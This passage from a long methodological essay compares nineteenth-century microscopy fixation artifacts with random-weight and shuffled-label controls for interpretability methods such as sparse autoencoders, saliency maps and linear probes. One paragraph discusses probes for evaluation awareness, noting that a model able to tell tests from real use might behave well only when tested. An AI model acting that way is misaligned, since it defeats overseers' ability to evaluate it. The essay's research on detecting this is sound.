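Rasmussen, Culp and Hudson were writing about bacteria, but in interpretability too, methods that share a preparation step share its artifacts, so their agreement does not rule those artifacts out. For example, one kind of sparse autoencoder penalises the total strength of the active latents, and another, which Heap and colleagues used, keeps a fixed number of the strongest. Different teams could train the two kinds with different losses, and a latent that appeared in both might seem well confirmed.

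Imagine a network that represents two features, A and B, as perpendicular directions and uses them separately. Each feature has strength 1 when present. In the text the researchers feed to the network, both features occur together on 8 percent of tokens, A alone on 1 percent, B alone on 1 percent, and neither on 90 percent. Each autoencoder already has a latent for A and a latent for B. Would adding a third latent, C, that points halfway between them help?

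With a small penalty λ, and ignoring the slight shrinkage it causes, the first design pays on average

without C: 0.08 × 2λ + 0.02 × λ = 0.18λ

with C: 0.08 × 1.41λ + 0.02 × λ ≈ 0.13λ

so it gains from adding C. Let the second design keep only one latent per token. Without C it has to drop either A or B whenever they occur together, which gives an average squared error of 0.08. With C the error is zero, so it gains too. The two methods now agree on a combined feature that the network does not use, and they agree because both prefer one active latent to two.

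A careful researcher might add a method that does not assume sparsity, such as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most without limiting how many directions are active at once. Here that direction is again halfway between A and B, and it accounts for about 94 percent of the variation. All three methods give the same wrong result because they all use text in which A and B rarely occur apart. Researchers choose the text before applying any of the methods, just as microscopists applied the fixative before either slicing or fracturing the specimen.

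Changing the text separates the two causes. Suppose A and B still each occur on 9 percent of tokens, but independently, so that they coincide on only 0.81 percent. Principal component analysis then does not single out the halfway direction or any other direction in that plane. Including C still helps the sparse autoencoders, but only about a tenth as much as before, and with a limited dictionary the latent would probably be more useful for something else.

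## Attribution maps tested on networks with random weights

A researcher who doubts that a structure is real can sometimes test it without a second method, by running the same method on something known to lack the structure and checking whether it appears anyway. This check, called a blank control, entered microscopy in the nineteenth century, and Alfred Fischer in Leipzig and William Bate Hardy in Cambridge both published extensive versions of it in 1899. A group based mostly at Google Brain applied the same idea to attribution maps in 2018.

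### Fixing egg white

Biologists of the time disagreed about the structure of protoplasm, their name for the living material of the cell. In fixed cells they saw nets, fibres, foams or granules, and each had its supporters. In 1890 the anatomist Richard Altmann proposed that the granules were the elementary units of life.

Fischer suspected that Altmann's fixatives produced the granules Altmann saw. Liu (2016), in *Visions of Life and Matter*, describes how in 1894 Fischer added five fixatives in turn, including Altmann's mixture, to plain solutions of peptone, a partly digested protein. Every fixative produced granules that looked like Altmann's, and Fischer could wash, dry and stain them like bacteria.

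In the 1880s Gottfried Berthold and Frank Schwarz treated egg white, gelatin and glue with the fixatives that biologists used on cells. Otto Bütschli, who thought protoplasm was a foam, made foams from stale olive oil. He showed them to colleagues without saying what they were, and one colleague guessed that the sample was an egg cell.

In his 1899 book, Fischer was much more systematic, testing up to nineteen fixatives on a range of proteins. Eggeling (1900) reports in a review of the book, *Alfred Fischer, Fixierung, Färbung und Bau des Protoplasmas*, that some proteins formed separate granules and others formed fine nets. Fischer thought both began as tiny grains. If the dissolved protein diffuses quickly, it settles in layers on the existing grains, which grow. If it diffuses slowly, new grains form in the gaps between the old ones and link up into a net. So two rival theories of protoplasm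 might have differed partly because proteins diffuse at different speeds.

Hardy worked mainly with egg white and gelatin. Egg white fixed with mercuric chloride formed a net whose mesh size depended on the egg white's concentration. In gelatin, the concentration changed the kind of structure. With less than 5 grams of gelatin per 100 cubic centimetres, Hardy saw small spheres joined by bars. With 7 to 15 grams, the same fixative produced a solid mass full of holes about 7 micrometres across.

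One of Hardy's tests needed no microscope. A gelatin jelly could withstand a pressure of about 400 pounds per square inch without losing water. After treatment with formaldehyde, it was firmer and still transparent, but Hardy could squeeze water out of it by hand. The fixative had evidently rearranged the inside of the jelly. Hardy found that cells reacted to fixatives in the same way, and concluded that "a large part" of the structure in fixed cells "is an artifact".

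A blank can contain more than the researcher thinks. Fischer injected peptone into elder pith, whose dead cells acted as small containers, and then added a fixative. The result looked like a plant cell, with a nucleus in the middle and threads of granules radiating from it. Fischer later worked out that the nucleus was a real remnant of the elder's own cell, not a product of the fixative as it had first seemed. The precipitate had started on the remnant, much as crystals start on a speck of dust. Where a cell held two or three remnants, threads also formed between them and looked like the figures in a dividing cell.

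Some of the structures Fischer imitated turned out to exist. Dividing cells do contain radiating fibres, and many of Altmann's granules were probably mitochondria, although they were not the units of life he took them for. Eggeling notes that Fischer did not dismiss all the radiating figures as artifacts. The peptone experiment made a granule in a fixed cell much weaker evidence for a granule in the living cell, but it could not show that the living cell had none. *Native aggregation as a cause of origin of temporary cellular structures* (2010) describes the protein-solution results as a crisis for the study of cell structure. It adds that visible structures can appear when a cell becomes active as well as when it is fixed.

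### Randomising an image classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution maps, which they call saliency maps, on networks with random weights. They relate their tests to randomisation tests in statistics and do not mention microscopy. A network with random weights has the same design as the trained one but has learned nothing. If a method gives nearly the same map for both networks from the same photograph, the map does not depend on what the trained network learned.

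The largest network they tested was Inception v3, a classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. In cascading randomisation, they started at the output, replaced the weights of one block of layers with random numbers, and made a new map. They then randomised the next block as well, and continued until no trained weights remained after 17 steps. In separate runs, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

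Four measures were used to compare the maps. Two were rank correlations, which show how closely two maps agree when their pixels are ranked by score. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The first kept the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, and the second ignored them. The third measure compared local patterns of brightness, and the fourth compared the directions of edges.

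| Method | How it makes the map | Result with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each derivative by the pixel value | Outline stays, signs become unrelated |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up derivatives between an empty image and the photograph, then multiplies by the pixel values | Outline stays, signs become unrelated |
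| Guided backpropagation | Works like the gradient, but drops negative values on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map | Almost no change |

In one photograph, of a small bird called a junco, the bird was still recognisable in the gradient × input and integrated gradients maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation of the scores' absolute values also remained fairly high. When the signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that can't be seen from the strength of the scores alone.

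Adebayo and colleagues used a different blank in their second test. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained a new network until it matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it did no better than chance. They give the example of CT scans. If someone assigns the diagnoses at random and the map stays the same, the map did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

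The gradient and GradCAM maps changed a lot in this test too. The guided backpropagation map changed somewhat, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. A viewer could easily take such a map for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which can outline a bird in a photo by marking sharp changes in brightness, without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

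### How the picture gets through

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel had argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decisions.

A small network shows how random weights can return a picture. Let the class score be

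S(x) = Σₖ vₖ max(0, wₖ·x)

where x is a patch of the image, each wₖ is a filter with random weights, and each vₖ is either +1 or −1 at random. A filter is active if wₖ·x is above zero, which means that it happens to resemble the patch a little. The ordinary gradient adds up vₖwₖ over all the active filters. About half of these have a negative vₖ, so the small resemblances mostly cancel out and leave noise.

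Guided backpropagation drops the terms with a negative vₖ. It sums the remaining filters, which all resemble the patch slightly, so their differences tend to cancel and their resemblance to the patch adds up. For a colour patch of three by three pixels, which has 27 values, and 1,000 filters with normally distributed weights, the guided map has a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the patch, where 1 would be a perfect copy apart from brightness. For the ordinary gradient, the similarity is typically about 0.2 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive.

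Gradient × input reflects the image more directly, because the map is zero wherever the pixel is zero. Suppose half the pixels in an image are black and half white, and two random networks have unrelated gradients. Both maps are zero on the black half, so the rank correlation between their absolute values is about 0.86, although the networks share only the image. If four-fifths of the pixels are black, which is roughly right for a handwritten digit, the correlation is about 0.98. When signs are kept, the expected correlation is zero in both cases. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern.

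A network's design can also put structure into a map. Many image classifiers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a very simple convolutional network with a single filter of three by three pixels. The gradient at a pixel depends only on where the filter is active nearby. The filter is active either everywhere or nowhere across an even patch of sky, so the map is flat there. At an edge, the pattern of activity changes and a line appears in the map. Even the plain gradient, which passed the test on Inception v3, can therefore show edges when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a map may still be informative to someone studying the network's design.

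### The choice of task

A map can also stay the same because the correct map is the same for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its image. A good map for the trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, and a good map should then highlight it too. Photographs in ImageNet often have the same problem, because many of them contain one object near the centre.

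They describe this as confounding, since the task determines both what the network learns and the test images. To separate the two, they made tasks in which a trained network should use a part of the image that a random one would not. In one, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both were 99 percent accurate. In another, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. This network was about 77 percent accurate.

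Guided backpropagation did well on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the digit or the shape, whichever the network had learned to identify. For the paired photographs, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both objects. The plain gradient gave similar results, so the test no longer ranked one method above the other.

The evidence consists of example maps, which is a weakness because maps can mislead, but here the experimenters knew which object mattered. The results are also compatible with the image-recovery theory. Guided backpropagation only passes values back through active units. If training has made a network's units stay inactive for baboons, the baboon will probably disappear from the map even if the method simply recovers whatever the active units respond to. Guided backpropagation's maps can therefore depend on the weights, although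 they did not on the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues chose, and those tasks were not unusual.

### Noise and incomplete randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the methods with the worst results in the randomisation test could have the best results in a different test. They took the 30 regions of an image that each method scored highest, replaced them one by one with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. The regions identified by guided backpropagation mattered more to the prediction than those identified by the plain gradient. The same was true of several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs by passing it back layer by layer.

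Most of the researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result. Their blurring test may also favour maps that look like edge maps, because blurring changes sharp edges more than smooth areas. They acknowledge that partly blurred photographs are unlike the images the network was trained on, and that other ways of altering the image would give different results. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, mentions the same mismatch between tests but accepts the randomisation test. It concludes that methods like guided backpropagation cannot effectively help users understand a model.

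The stronger part of the criticism is mathematical. The local pattern measure used in 2018 is the structural similarity index, or SSIM. For two patches A and B, one factor in it is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returns fresh random noise every time, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.05 and the usual constant of 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the factor is then about 0.009. The test takes low similarity as a good result, so a method that produced nothing but noise would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are in fact rather noisy, which may explain part of their success.

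Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are five times as large, and the next layer has random weights. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 6 percent of the time.

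Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, a classifier with many of them, randomising one late layer left the scores for the thousand classes strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also barely changed, and a larger change would have made it less accurate. The same objection should apply to the transformers behind most language models, because they have skip connections throughout.

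In one of the earlier criticisms that Binder and colleagues summarise, Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passed the test if the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. This agrees with the signed results in the 2018 paper. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested image and text classifiers and found that the same method could do well or badly depending on the network and the task.

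### Repairs and later use

Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights have any effect on the map, and not to rank the methods that pass. They suggest comparing only the parts of the image that the lower layers respond to, or removing whatever comes through the skip connections before comparing. Both changes would make the test fairer, but Binder and colleagues admit that the details would have to vary with the kind of network, whereas the original test was attractive partly because it worked on any network.

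Anna Hedström and colleagues have proposed two repairs that are easier to apply generally. The first averages the maps over several noisy copies of the input, which reduces the effect of random variation in any single map. The second randomises the whole network and measures whether the map becomes more complex, without comparing the two maps directly. A method that returns pure noise gets no credit under this second version, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation, and an edge detector gets none either.

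Researchers have continued to use the original test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The maps changed considerably when the researchers randomised the weights, which they took to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

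Passing the test shows that the weights affect the map, but the map may still misrepresent what they do. If every gradient map were turned upside down, the flipped maps would change exactly as much as the originals when the weights were randomized, so they would pass with the same rank correlations. Yet they would highlight the wrong part of nearly every photograph.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a more realistic example from 2019, in which researchers altered images so that the network's output stayed the same while the attribution map changed arbitrarily. Such maps can be very sensitive to the network's weights but still be poor evidence of why it gave its answer.

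A failure supports a firmer conclusion, provided that randomising the weights changed what the network does and that the trained and random networks should have had different maps. The method is then unsuitable for any question about what the network learned on that task, such as why it makes a particular mistake. The highlighted pixels may still have been important to the trained network. A classifier may well use the outline of the junco, just as cells contained some of the granules that Altmann saw, but a map that shows the outline regardless of the weights is not evidence that the classifier uses it.

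A network with fully random weights is only one possible blank. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing among several, including networks with a single block randomised and networks saved partway through training. A map that looks the same halfway through training as at the end cannot explain an ability the network acquired in between, even if the map looks quite different with random weights.

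## Probes tested on networks with random weights

Researchers can apply the same blank control to probes as to attribution maps. They train one probe on the activations of the trained network and another on those of a network with random weights, then compare the scores. The probe on the random network often scores surprisingly well, because that network's activations still depend on the text and because the probe itself is trained.

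### How structure survives random layers

Take a single random layer h = Wx, where x is the input and W is a square table of random numbers. Suppose a linear probe could read some property straight from the input as w·x. A probe with the weights v = (Wᵀ)⁻¹w can then read it from h equally well, because

v·h = w·x

Almost any random table of weights has an inverse, so the layer scrambles the input without losing information. The probe learns to unscramble it from the labelled examples.

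Many layers also set negative numbers to zero. This loses some information but can make a property easier to read. Suppose a film review is negative if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad", and positive if it contains both or neither. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the first and second word occur, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ separates the two groups. But if the layer contains a unit h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), then x₁ + x₂ − 2h is 1 for every negative review and 0 for every positive one. A random unit is unlikely to have exactly these weights, but nearly any unit that is active for some of the four combinations and not for others will do, as long as the probe can also read x₁ and x₂.

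In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through a network with random weights and trained a linear probe to recover them. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts, which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. When the random layer had about 100 units, R² was already close to 1, as it was for a trained network.

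The probe can also learn the task by itself. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word from the activations can memorise a tag for it. It then scores well even if the activations contain no information about grammar.

### Random encoders and control tasks

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested this on LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. A probe on the first layer of a trained language model assigned the right part of speech to 96.7 percent of words. A probe on the first layer of an untrained LSTM reached 93.7 percent, and giving every word its most common tag reached 89.9 percent. The gap between the two probes widened when Zhang and Bowman trained them on only 1 percent of the labelled sentences. The probe on the trained network then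 scored 94.8 percent and the one on the untrained network 74.5 percent, below the 81.8 percent reached by the most-common-tag method.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of words and their tags, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activation. Probes on the untrained LSTMs were more accurate than probes on any trained one. Training had evidently made the networks worse at preserving exact words and better at representing grammar.

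Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, compared two well-known trained sentence encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, with random methods of combining word embeddings. Averaged over ten tasks, the best random method scored 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken around a month to train. Wieting and Kiela note that the comparison with SkipThought is not entirely fair, because SkipThought used older word embeddings. The word embeddings in the random methods were themselves trained, so the result mainly shows how little the encoders added to them.

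A different control keeps the trained network and changes the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in the real task and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "The" might always be a plural noun, for example. A probe can solve this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined

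selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it for ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs.

| Activations and probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, probe with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, probe with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
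| ELMo layer 2, linear probe | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word embeddings, linear probe | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it can also learn almost any arbitrary list of tags. Its mistakes suggest that it was working out some tags itself. In the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", it labelled "Systems" as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang think it combined two pieces of information, that the word ended in "s" and that it was part of a name.

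The last two rows show how comparing accuracy with a random network could miss what a trained network has learned about parts of speech. ELMo's second layer beats the untrained LSTM by only 0.3 points on real tags, but scores 10.5 points lower on random tags. Word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe that does equally well there on real tags must be relying on something else, probably grammar that the network learned.

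Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it. Their results complicate this, since the same linear probe scored from 65.2 to 75.7 percent on random tags depending on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

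*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task itself. It notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, which makes the control task easier in this respect than tagging real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising makes the message longer, so researchers do not have to tune the probe for selectivity first.

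*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. This claim is too strong if "encode" means that the network learned the property, because the untrained LSTM in the table has a selectivity of 20.6.

### A test with many random networks

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random-network control into a statistical test. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on B networks with random weights and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. If k of them do, the p-value is

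p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 if up to four match the trained network.

Adding the ones includes the trained network in the group. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks, so it would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. The test is therefore valid for any B, and a larger B only allows smaller p-values.

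This matters when researchers test many layers. BERT-base, the language model in two of the appendix's experiments, has twelve. A strict correction for twelve tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0042, and reaching it takes at least 239 random networks, so 100 are not enough. Researchers could use fewer by taking each network's best layer as its score and running one test, although this would not show which layer was responsible.

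Each of the three experiments used 100 random networks and tenfold cross-validation, which means training the probe on nine tenths of the data and testing it on the remaining tenth, with each tenth held out in turn.

**Sentiment.** The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe on every layer to tell positive from negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks, although the advantage grew in the later layers. With only 1,000 sentences, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 points at 70 percent accuracy, so the test could easily miss a small effect of training.

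In the part-of-speech test, the probes labelled individual words in 500 sentences of news text. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier studies, and only these layers scored significantly above the random networks. According to the appendix, this does not mean the other layers lack the information. Much of it can be read from the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the other layers have no measurable advantage over a random network.

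Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes can read the coordinates of places from language models, and many readers took this as evidence that the models contain a map of the world. The appendix repeats one of their experiments on Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The probe predicted latitude and longitude from activations averaged over the tokens of a place name. R² was about 0.45 from the embeddings alone, before any layer had run, and fell to about 0.38 by the last layer of the random networks. The probe scored slightly higher on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores.

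The trained layers of Pythia therefore add some geographic information to what is already in the embeddings. They may not add much, though, since even a slight improvement could amount to 25 standard deviations when the random networks differ so little from one another.

Unlike the random versions of BERT, the random versions of Pythia kept their trained embeddings. Training may already have placed the names of nearby cities close together in those embeddings, so the R² of 0.45 they gave is not what an untrained network would give. This blank resembles Fischer's elder pith, which still contained a remnant of a real cell. It is suitable for testing what the layers contribute, but testing what the whole network learned would require randomising the embeddings as well.

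### Present, computed and used

A probe may do better than random guessing on a trained network just by reading information that was already plain in the input. Researchers can account for this by also testing probes on networks with random weights and crediting the trained network only with the difference in accuracy.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) reports an extreme case in networks trained on brain scans. A probe could tell which hospital or university had made a scan, with a score of 0.948 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe scored 0.956 on an untrained copy of the network and about 0.95 on the raw image shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, so the first score isn't evidence that the network learned about scanners in training. Rahbar distinguishes three reasons why a probe may succeed: training taught the network the property, the network's design preserves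 it, or it is obvious in the input. Telling them apart requires probing both a random network and the raw input.

When people say that a network "represents" something, they often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the information is present in the activations, that the network computed it, and that the network uses it.

Information about the prompt is almost guaranteed to be present in a language model's activations, even before training. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer language model gives different activations for different prompts with probability one, both at its random starting point and after training. They checked billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no two with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt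 from one layer's activations by trying possible tokens in turn. A city's latitude could therefore be found from an untrained model's activations by recovering the city's name and looking it up. A linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read the property. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, because the information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read.

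To support the claim that the trained network computed a property, a probe should do better on that network than on both random networks and the raw input. Even then, the result is somewhat ambiguous because a random network can also compute things, as the unit that detected "not bad" did, so the comparison measures what training added.

Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest reversing the probe by predicting the activations from the property and measuring how much of their variation it explains. In their simulation, an ordinary probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly from both the random and the trained network. In reverse, the numbers explained about 20 percent of the variation in the random network and 99 percent in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. The network may still use the property even if the figure is low, because important information can lie in a direction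 along which the activations vary little.

Neither kind of probe can show that a network uses a property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Ravichander and colleagues from 2021, in which probes detected properties that came from a network's word embeddings and that the network did not need for its task. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to remove or change that property and see what happens to the output.

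### Controls in recent probe studies

Studies that include an untrained network have had mixed results. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports on probes trained on a network that designs molecules. For drug-likeness, the probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. The two scores differed by no more than 0.036 for any property, and the paper does not treat high probe scores as evidence of chemical knowledge.

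In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), researchers trained small transformers on properties of permutations, then probed them for properties they had not been trained on. Probes averaged an R² of 0.207 on networks trained on one property, slightly below the 0.215 on untrained networks, and 0.308 on networks trained on eight. Without the untrained networks for comparison, the 0.207 would have looked like evidence that training on one property had led networks to represent others to a modest degree.

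Large language models can pass the random-weights control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features directly in the numbers of an activation, without training a probe, and measures how well they separate the relevant words, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 when trained and 0.608 with random weights, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.763 and 0.603, and Mistral 7B scored 0.844 and 0.679. The random-weight scores are above chance because similar embeddings stay similar after random layers, but they are well below the trained scores.

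The language-model results come from a single set of random weights per model, and *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) gives a reason to use more. This study probed networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and the random version matched or beat the trained one in 9 of 23 comparisons. Two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115. On one task, most of the trained networks led by only 0.032 to 0.065, so a different random draw could have removed some of these leads. It is much less likely to remove gaps of 0.16 or more, like those in the language models.

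Researchers can also make the control too weak by accident. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, an image network, for the positions of people and animals in computer-generated drawings. The trained network reached an R² of 0.88, and versions with random weights reached 0.33. But the probes had a fixed penalty on large probe weights, which is harsher on random networks because their activations vary less. When the researchers tuned the penalty, the random networks rose to 0.66. The trained network was still clearly better, especially on small animals, but more than half of the original gap had come from the probes' settings.

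The choice of layer can have a similar effect. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) compares trained and random networks at the trained network's best layer. This favours the trained network, so the study also reports the random network's result at its own best layer.

Many researchers use shuffled labels as the control. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), a second probe at every layer is trained on randomly reassigned labels, and the real probe has to beat it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), such controls scored about 24 percent on a task with nested brackets, while real probes reached 100 percent. This shows that the real probes found a connection between activations and labels that holds for new examples, but it cannot show where that connection came from. Shuffled labels contain no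 pattern that carries over to new examples, so the control will score near its baseline on any network, trained or not.

A control is more informative when it keeps the shortcut that the researchers are worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting only the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks for a different shortcut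 by training a classifier on short strings of characters from the text, without the language model's activations.

The choice of control matters in practice for probes meant to detect whether a language model can tell a test from real use, since a model that can tell might behave well only during tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with random directions in the activations of six models. The random directions scored near 0.5, while the probes scored 0.7 or more. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also uses random directions, and adds simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens.

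Random directions would probably fail to separate test questions from real conversations in an untrained network too, so their failure in a trained one cannot show that the model learned the distinction. A probe trained on an untrained network might separate them by their differences in wording. *Excess Separability* faces the same problem when it tests whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, and it requires a comparison with the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of text. Prompt length is a useful first baseline, but a classifier that uses all the words would be much harder to beat.

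## Sparse autoencoders tested against random baselines

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by randomising either the network they are studying or the SAE itself. Heap and colleagues randomised the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a trained network and held parts of the SAE at random values. In microscopy, randomising the network would be like replacing the specimen, as Fischer did when he fixed peptone instead of cells. Randomising the SAE would be more like deliberately spoiling the preparation of a real cell. Neither group makes this comparison with microscopy.

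### Randomising the network

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained SAEs on five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | Ordinary text |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | Ordinary text |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | All redrawn at random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Ordinary text |
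| Re-randomised, without embeddings | The same, but the trained embeddings stay | Ordinary text |
| Noise control | As trained | Fresh random numbers in place of every token's embedding |

In the noise control, a word has a different random embedding each time it occurs, so the network receives no usable information about the text.

Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens and gave them 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They picked 100 latents at random from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

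On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap between them and the trained model narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs' reconstruction quality followed a broadly similar pattern, and was often far worse for the noise control than for any other version. Repeating some of the experiments with a billion tokens made little difference.

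The noise control's low scores are as informative as the overlap. The SAE and the describing model did not produce convincing latents from input without structure, whereas Fischer's fixatives made granules in a solution that had none. So whatever made the random networks' latents easy to describe must have depended on the text.

This test can't use "loss recovered", a common measure of how much of a network's ability to predict text survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A random network predicts text very badly with either the real activation or the reconstruction, so the measure is uninformative for it.

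The re-randomised models resembled the trained one more closely than the untrained step-0 model did, especially at larger model sizes. Heap and colleagues suspect the reason is that training changes the overall size of the weights, which their re-randomisation preserved. A researcher who used only the step-0 model as a blank might therefore have seen a larger gap and credited it to learned features.

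### How many tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues had expected the latents to differ even where the scores did not, and they found a measure that shows this. They took the passages where a latent was most active and added up its activation on each distinct token. If pₜ is the share that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

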